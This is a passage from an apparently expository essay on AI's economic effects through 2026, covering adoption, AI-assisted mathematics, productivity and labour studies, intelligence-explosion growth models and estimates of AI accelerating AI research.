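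This power weakens when exporters use it, because customers look for alternatives. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports an International Energy Agency estimate that countries' efforts to protect themselves after the war could reduce oil demand by more than 4% by 2035.

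## Artificial intelligence from 2022 to December 2026

Coal and oil have more than a century of records, while the present kind of AI has four years, counting from OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first tune these numbers on a large collection of writing and code until the network predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Some language models, called reasoning models, produce intermediate steps before their final answer. To build an agent, developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and run it in a loop, so that the model can use the result of each action to choose the next.

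The strongest models can now write and repair software, work through long documents and images, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, OpenAI announced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Models still fail at some things people find easy, and the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Some models are not released to the public immediately. In October, Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest model, to a selected group of cybersecurity specialists (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

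### How widely and how deeply people use AI

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. It had passed a billion earlier in the year, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, though CTV News reported that the company had expected to do so sooner. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to October. Adding the two figures would count many people twice, and a monthly user may have opened the app only once.

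Most of this use is free and fairly light. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. In September, just over 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese technology report. That is about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's users. Codex alone had about 2 million weekly users earlier in the year, so the group of heavier users is growing much faster than the total.

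Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives no figures for daily use of Gemini, but it does report how many tokens (fragments of text or other data, each about the size of a short word) its models process for software developers and businesses. In one year, this rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. The figure is a better measure of computing than of usefulness, because an agent can use many tokens on a task that fails.

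The best public log data are older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reported that 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of fewer than four a day each. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 to 73 per cent in a year.

Surveys suggest that many people use AI at work, but for only a small share of their working hours. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that about 37 per cent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in August 2025, and that this use took up 5.7 per cent of the country's working hours. Workers' own estimates imply that it saved about 1.6 per cent of all working hours. AI can evidently have a billion users and still save little labour, though the saving has probably grown since then as agents have spread.

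### Discoveries and the human part in them

Mathematics has changed most visibly. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication. Some of these formulas are reversible close to any given point, meaning that two different inputs near that point never produce the same output. The conjecture was that such a formula must then be reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. His formula has three variables and sends three different inputs to one output:

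(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) → (−1/4, 0, 0)

Anyone can check this with pencil and paper, but finding the formula was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that more than a thousand terms have to cancel for the formula to be reversible near every point. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

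People contributed the question and later much of the explanation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the formula with proof-checking software. They report that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the formula. Tao then explained geometrically why the formula works, using a chatbot to confirm some of his calculations. In July the conjecture was still open for two variables.

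Humans contributed less to a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. If a company knows the cost of each possible cable link between towns, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Computer scientists had sought a method that finds this tree in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November 2026, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

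This problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. But the solution will save cable companies almost nothing, because the best earlier method was slower than the ideal only by a factor that grows very slowly and stays below five for any network anyone could build.

Other researchers share the work with AI more evenly. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on a related problem, includes two theorems based on ideas that the researchers developed in discussion with ChatGPT-6 Astra. The researchers checked everything themselves.

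AI now produces mathematics faster than people can absorb it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once, some with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. One result concerns how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey had shown that it takes at least five, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI proved that it takes at least six, using an entirely different approach, as the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. When he first heard of the result, he had assumed that OpenAI had searched for a bigger network. In November Anthropic proved the generalised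 Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

These results are strong evidence of what AI can do but weak evidence of how much it has changed daily life. An AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof would not change how anyone builds quantum computers. Countries spend very little on pure mathematics, so the share-times-saving rule gives these discoveries almost no economic value, as it did for early printed books. Any large effect would have to come through spillovers, perhaps decades later.

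Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, but a new drug has to go through trials in patients. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and by their own estimates it saved the scientists an average of almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Time saved in one part of research had moved the bottleneck to testing and checking. Google and Google DeepMind belong to a company that sells AI.

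Greater use of AI doesn't guarantee better science. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58 per cent of researchers worldwide used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, but only 22 per cent of American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, which would exaggerate AI's apparent effect on output. Most of the papers also predate modern chatbots.

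### From code to finished products

Programming should show AI's effects on work early, because programmers adopted it quickly and keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. But developers could also have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

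In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so some of the additional software may have had few users.

A large increase in coding speed can produce a much smaller increase in released software. Suppose a team spends 36 per cent of its time writing code and the rest on design, review and testing. AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 per cent, and changes nothing else. Coding then takes 13 per cent of the original time, and the whole job takes 77 per cent, so the team can release 30 per cent more software. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56 per cent more unless the other work also sped up. This example uses 36 per cent because it fits the reported results, and real teams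 may have different bottlenecks.

Outside programming, some of the best evidence comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Newer workers gained much more, and the most experienced gained little. The company used an early language model in 2020 and 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how much today's agents could do.

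People's own estimates of how much time AI saves them may be unreliable. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks, choosing at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved too much since then for the slowdown to show how they affect programmers now. The programmers' mistake is still relevant because the surveys of scientists and American workers both rely on people's own estimates of time saved.

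### GDP, productivity and jobs

So far, AI's clearest effect on the American economy has come from construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the stock market boom that came with it. The gain is small relative to what companies are spending because most of the money goes on imports. If a firm builds a $10 billion data centre and buys $7 billion of the equipment abroad, the project directly adds only $3 billion to American GDP.

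This contribution to GDP measures spending on building AI rather than the benefits of using it. A railway company's spending on track likewise raised Britain's output before the first train ran. The spending on AI counts towards GDP even if investors have misjudged demand. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

Official statistics can't settle the matter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in business output per hour above 2 per cent in 2024, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but only a little of this increase can have been due to AI. The saving of 1.6 per cent of working hours estimated by Bick, Blandin and Deming had built up over nearly three years, so even if workers had used all the saved time to produce more, it would have added only about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Productivity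 growth also varies with the business cycle, and statisticians often revise the figures.

GDP also misses most of the value of free services. In 2025, economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplied by 82 million users and twelve months, this gives about $97 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of GDP. The figure is rough because people may find it hard to price something they get for free. But including it would still leave AI's measured effect so far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

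The evidence on jobs is clearest for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service ranked near the top. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

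Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, so AI was not the only possible cause of the decline. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of shocks that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but not of a shock that hits junior programmers more than junior accountants. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or check their work, which is easier to explain by AI than by interest rates.

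*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but neither pay nor hours changed noticeably. The first estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. These results are compatible with a loss of openings for beginners, which can be hidden in an average over workers of all ages. The data also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much.

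### The price of a fixed level of performance

The cost of using AI has fallen faster than any effect on output has grown. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. The price of matching the original GPT-4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year. At that rate, $40 worth of work would cost $1 a year later and 2.5 cents the year after that.

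The rate at which prices fell varied between tests, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines covered short periods, so they may not have lasted. Developers also train models for the abilities that well-known tests measure, so a small model that matches GPT-4 on a test may still do worse on a customer's messy files. A lower price per token may not make an answer cheaper, because a reasoning model may use many times more tokens than an older model to answer the same question.

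Users' spending can rise while the price of a given level of performance falls, because many users move to the newest model. The best models are also not becoming free. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model, and that it offered consumers the newly released Gemini 4 Argon only on paid plans. The fall in price mainly means that work AI can do today is likely to become very cheap, including for people who can't afford the best models now.

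### How far early data can settle the final size

The data on use and price make it less likely that AI will be a small transition. About one person in seven already uses ChatGPT each week, so AI will not remain a specialist tool. Cost will not prevent wider use of today's abilities. Progress in mathematics also shows that AI can do more than rearrange answers people have already found.

AI's measured economic effect is still far smaller than that of industrialisation. To match De Long's eightfold rise in income per head without working longer hours, people would have to cut the labour in each unit of output by 87.5 per cent. In August 2025, American workers estimated that AI was saving them 1.6 per cent of their working time. Extrapolating from that figure to 87.5 per cent requires assumptions about which tasks AI will eventually do and how well people can remove the bottlenecks around them,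 and four years of data are not enough to justify those assumptions.

Studies of work also describe AI systems that newer ones have since replaced. Bick, Blandin and Deming ran their survey 15 months before Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and the call centre's assistant was older than ChatGPT. Better statistics would help, but studies would still lag behind the models while models keep improving. A small early effect could also come from either a minor technology or a major one that has only started to spread. Steam had added almost nothing to British growth by 1800, so an economist then could not have predicted its later importance even from perfect records.

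## The argument that AI will be larger because it can automate invention

The main reason people give for expecting AI to have a very large effect is that it may be able to invent things. Printing spread ideas and steam engines replaced muscle power, but people still had to think of every improvement. An AI that could think of improvements might speed up progress in every technology, including AI.

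The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

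Economists have since turned the idea into an argument about growth:

1. Anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so the growth of technology has depended on how many people were looking for ideas.
2. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people to have ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. This loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children.
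3. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers allow, and it can buy more computers with what the economy produces.
4. Higher output would therefore again mean more minds, and more minds would mean higher output, without a wait of twenty years for each new mind to grow up.

The number of copies could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ a few thousand researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher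 would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its computers for research and none to serve customers.

Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Newcomen's engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design computer chips with software that runs on chips. But people did most of the thinking behind each improvement, so the number of engineers limited the pace. The argument that AI will be a larger transition depends on AI removing that limit.

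### Hanson's growth eras

Economic history gives some reason to expect another large acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson took De Long's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest with newer population figures. He found that three eras of steady growth fit the whole series well.

| Era | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the era before |
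|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson's model treats industrialisation as a long, gradual transition. When he wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years and, according to the model, growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. If another era arrived and growth became 144 to 246 times faster again, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson mentioned, as a possible cause, computers that replace most human labour.

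Two jumps are too few to support such a precise forecast. Hanson also fitted four eras, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. This version matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, but the same reasoning then puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. His dates are even less reliable. One way of calculating when the next era should begin gave 1976 and 1996, both of which had already passed.

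The data are also poor. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but scholars pieced together most early population figures from scattered evidence, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in an essay on long-run growth. De Long then inferred output from population. A smoothly accelerating curve can fit figures this rough about as well as a series of eras can. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that, on a crude analysis, the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on such a curve. If that is right, coal and steam may have continued an old acceleration instead of starting a new one, and their counterfactual effect would be smaller than Muehlhauser's charts suggest.

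Smooth curves have a bad record as forecasts, however. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the population on that date was a little over 8 billion. Proponents of the argument for AI can explain the failure, since the loop between output and population had broken. But then the old curve is evidence about AI only if AI restores the loop.

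### When machines can do all the work

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to operate them. If machines could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear, and output would depend on machines alone:

Y = A × K

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, including computers and robots, and A is the level of technology, or how much each unit of machinery produces in a year. Suppose people invest 20 per cent of output in new machines, and 5 per cent of existing machines wear out each year. Then:

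growth of K = 0.20 × A − 0.05

In a rich country today, capital is worth very roughly three years' output, which makes A about one-third, so the stock of machines would grow by 1.7 per cent a year. Growth would rise to 8.3 per cent if technology doubled, and to 30 per cent if it became a little over five times as good. The higher growth rate would last because the machines keep producing more machines, whereas in an economy that needs workers, a single improvement in technology raises output but the extra growth eventually fades.

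Whether growth gets that fast depends on what it costs to replace a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculate that if people invest 20 per cent of output, growth can exceed 30 per cent a year once the hardware to do one worker's job costs less than about $15,000. By coincidence, they estimated that the hardware already cost about that much in 2023, for an AI that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times the one they used, the hardware would have cost $150,000, well above the threshold. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so closing that gap would take about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which an AI would need for physical work.

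The equation also assumes that machines can do *all* the work. If people still have to do even a few essential tasks, those tasks can hold growth well below these figures.

### When machines do the research

The output equation doesn't explain why technology improves. For that, economists use a second equation, a version of which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy discoveries run out.

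With human researchers, R grows only as fast as societies train and hire people. AI changes this. Let A measure how efficiently software runs AI researchers, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many of them. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ + φ − 1). It rises as technology improves only if λ + φ is greater than 1. If the sum is less than 1, the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the number of researchers. The table shows one case above 1 and one below, both starting from a technology level of 1 and growth of 10 per cent a year.

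| Level of technology | λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0, growing 10% a year | Year 0, growing 10% a year |
| 16 | Year 20, growing 20% a year | Year 40, growing 5% a year |
| 10,000 | Year 36, growing 100% a year | Year 360, growing 1% a year |

When φ is 0.5, the exponents add up to 1.25 and growth accelerates. When φ is 0, they add up to 0.75 and growth slows down, but technology still reaches 16 in year 40 because the researchers multiply. It would reach only 5 if their number were fixed.

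In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinite technology in year 40, so it must stop applying before then. Ord points out that each round of a real loop takes time, since somebody has to design, train and test each new system. He shows that progress can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while if rounds had a fixed length. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

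Ord also notes that this model accounts for growth in the number of researchers but not in their ability. An AI that became better at research as well as cheaper to run could improve faster than the equation implies.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence against acceleration is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. Technology has kept improving mainly because societies have kept hiring more researchers.

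Erdil and Besiroglu reduce the economy-wide result to a single number, λ ÷ (1 − φ) in the notation used here, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. It is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. The two cases in the table have returns of 1.5 and 0.75, while Bloom and his colleagues' data give about 0.32. With returns that low, a loop in which better technology only produces more researchers would slow down.

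But in a fully automated economy, extra output also pays for more machines. Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research. With returns of 0.32, the extra research eventually improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Since output is technology times machines (A × K), it rises by a factor of about 2.5. Doubling the inputs has more than doubled output, so growth can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this works as long as doubling the machines alone raises output by a factor of at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials could push the factor below that.

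Returns also appear to be higher in AI research than in the whole economy. Chan and colleagues report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average values, they calculate that if AI did all AI research and met no other limit, software would be improving ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half.

That speed depends on an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most economists assume that it less than doubles the rate. With the same returns but λ = 0.75, progress would take about two and a half years to become ten times as fast. That would still be extremely quick, so the exact pace matters less than whether returns exceed 1. For two of the three branches, the range of likely values for returns extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill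 also had to measure research effort by counting paper authors while computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

Other recent work suggests that better technology does little to speed up further progress. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by steady amounts, not steady percentages. If so, its percentage growth falls as its level rises. The data come from economies in which people did the research, so they don't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew with technology. They do suggest that better technology alone will not be enough to accelerate growth.

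### Experiments need computers and time

An AI researcher can have an idea in seconds but may need thousands of chips to test it. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers can sometimes predict how a big model will behave from very small ones, which would let them test ideas on fewer chips, but nobody knows how well this works for new methods.

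Training data may also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers can get around this shortage where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. An AI that works on AI can also test many of its changes quickly. Explosive progress in AI software might take much longer to reach medicine, where testing is slow.

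Building more computers could relieve the shortage of computing power, but factories and power stations take years to build. Davidson and three other economists showed in 2026 that if AI automated research on chips and software fast enough, growth could become explosive even while some tasks were still hard to automate. Chan and colleagues, who report the result, add that there are no good data on which tasks those would be.

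### Forecasts of growth at 30 per cent a year

Economists who write about this possibility usually define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30 per cent, output rises eightfold in eight years. By De Long's lower estimate, world income per head took two centuries to rise that much.

Tom Davidson popularised the threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that if people develop sufficiently advanced AI, there is about a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century. His key assumption is that such AI would let capital replace labour throughout the economy, including in research.

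Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also assume AI that can flexibly replace people in most or all tasks, but their estimate includes the chance that nobody ever builds it. Davidson's estimate does not, so they are considerably more confident than he was.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because bans failed in the first Industrial Revolution. England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and drawings until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. The precedent is only partly relevant, because England was trying to keep its methods from other countries, whereas governments could agree to restrict AI together. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the huge computers used for training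 are easier to regulate than a spinning machine, but they expect better software to make training cheaper.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that lets users choose such assumptions themselves. It combines a model of how computing power produces better AI, a model of how better AI automates tasks, and a growth model in which investors decide how much to spend on both. Its key assumption is that enough computing power and better algorithms will automate more and more tasks. Investment responds to expected profits, but expanding quickly adds costs. Because the results depend on what the user enters, *GATE* is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for estimating how likely explosive growth is.

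In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are about equal in size, total research effort would grow enormously. Their key assumption is that the extra thinking can make up for experiments and construction that don't speed up as much.

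They use the past century to show how difficult this pace would be. If events had happened ten times as fast, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day. People and governments would have had to make the same decisions without thinking any faster. If the decade also brought a century's worth of income growth at 2 per cent a year, incomes would grow by about 22 per cent a year. They might grow more slowly, since companies can take a long time to put inventions to use.

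### How much AI speeded up AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using AI to do much of their own research. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March and 26 per cent in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

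Such figures measure activity more than progress. Agents at OpenAI did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had more computers. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

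The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR, whose 2025 experiment found that programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

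*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Progress can also double in speed without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry had already sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models. METR's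 comparison period begins at about that time, so Anthropic's acceleration seems to have come on top of the earlier one.

If AI did double the pace, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Better models come from more computing power and better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
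2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these matter equally, a speed-up in research work counts only by its square root, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to this estimate. In April, however, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a speed-up of five times would be enough to double progress, while Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing.

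Staff may also be overestimating how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered the 2025 experiment. A new experiment has not resolved the question. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part in it because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low.

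Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She writes that a simple extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. But by her own reasoning, each further acceleration requires researchers to work much faster. Suppose computing power and software originally contributed equally to progress. To double the old pace, software has to improve three times as fast, which requires researchers to work nine times as fast. To quadruple it, software has to improve seven times as fast and researchers have to work 49 times as fast, even before the easy ideas run out. AI might make that possible, since companies can run more copies as well as better ones, but a tenfold speed-up so far doesn't guarantee it.

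Chan and colleagues concluded in September that AI's contribution was not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. If Anthropic's pace instead stays at twice the old rate, ten years of AI progress at the old rate will take five. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, which would require AI research to accelerate much further and researchers to turn better AI into new medicines, materials and machines at a similar pace.

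## The argument that AI will be no larger than earlier technologies

Faster research inside AI companies may not speed up growth in the wider economy. American income per head has risen by about 2 per cent a year on average since 1870. Electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none visibly changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, which points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has grown by far less.

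Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income about 20-fold in 150 years. In a text that the blog survival8 (2026) reposted, Jones describes a "pessimistic" case in which AI only keeps growth at that rate for another fifty years. Income would then rise about 2.7-fold. If growth would have slowed to 1 per cent without AI, because ideas are getting harder to find, income would have risen only 1.6-fold. AI would therefore have had a large effect even though growth never accelerated.

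### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024. He circulated it that year, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gives the published version. He applied the share-times-saving rule to the tasks that make up people's jobs:

1. AI could do most of the work in tasks that account for about 20 per cent of the economy.
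2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of the economy.
3. In early trials with writers and call-centre staff, AI saved an average of 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour was a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4 per cent.
4. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so total factor productivity would be about 0.66 per cent higher after ten years.

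That is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the trials used tasks that are easy to learn and check. He cut the figure to 0.53 per cent to allow for harder tasks.

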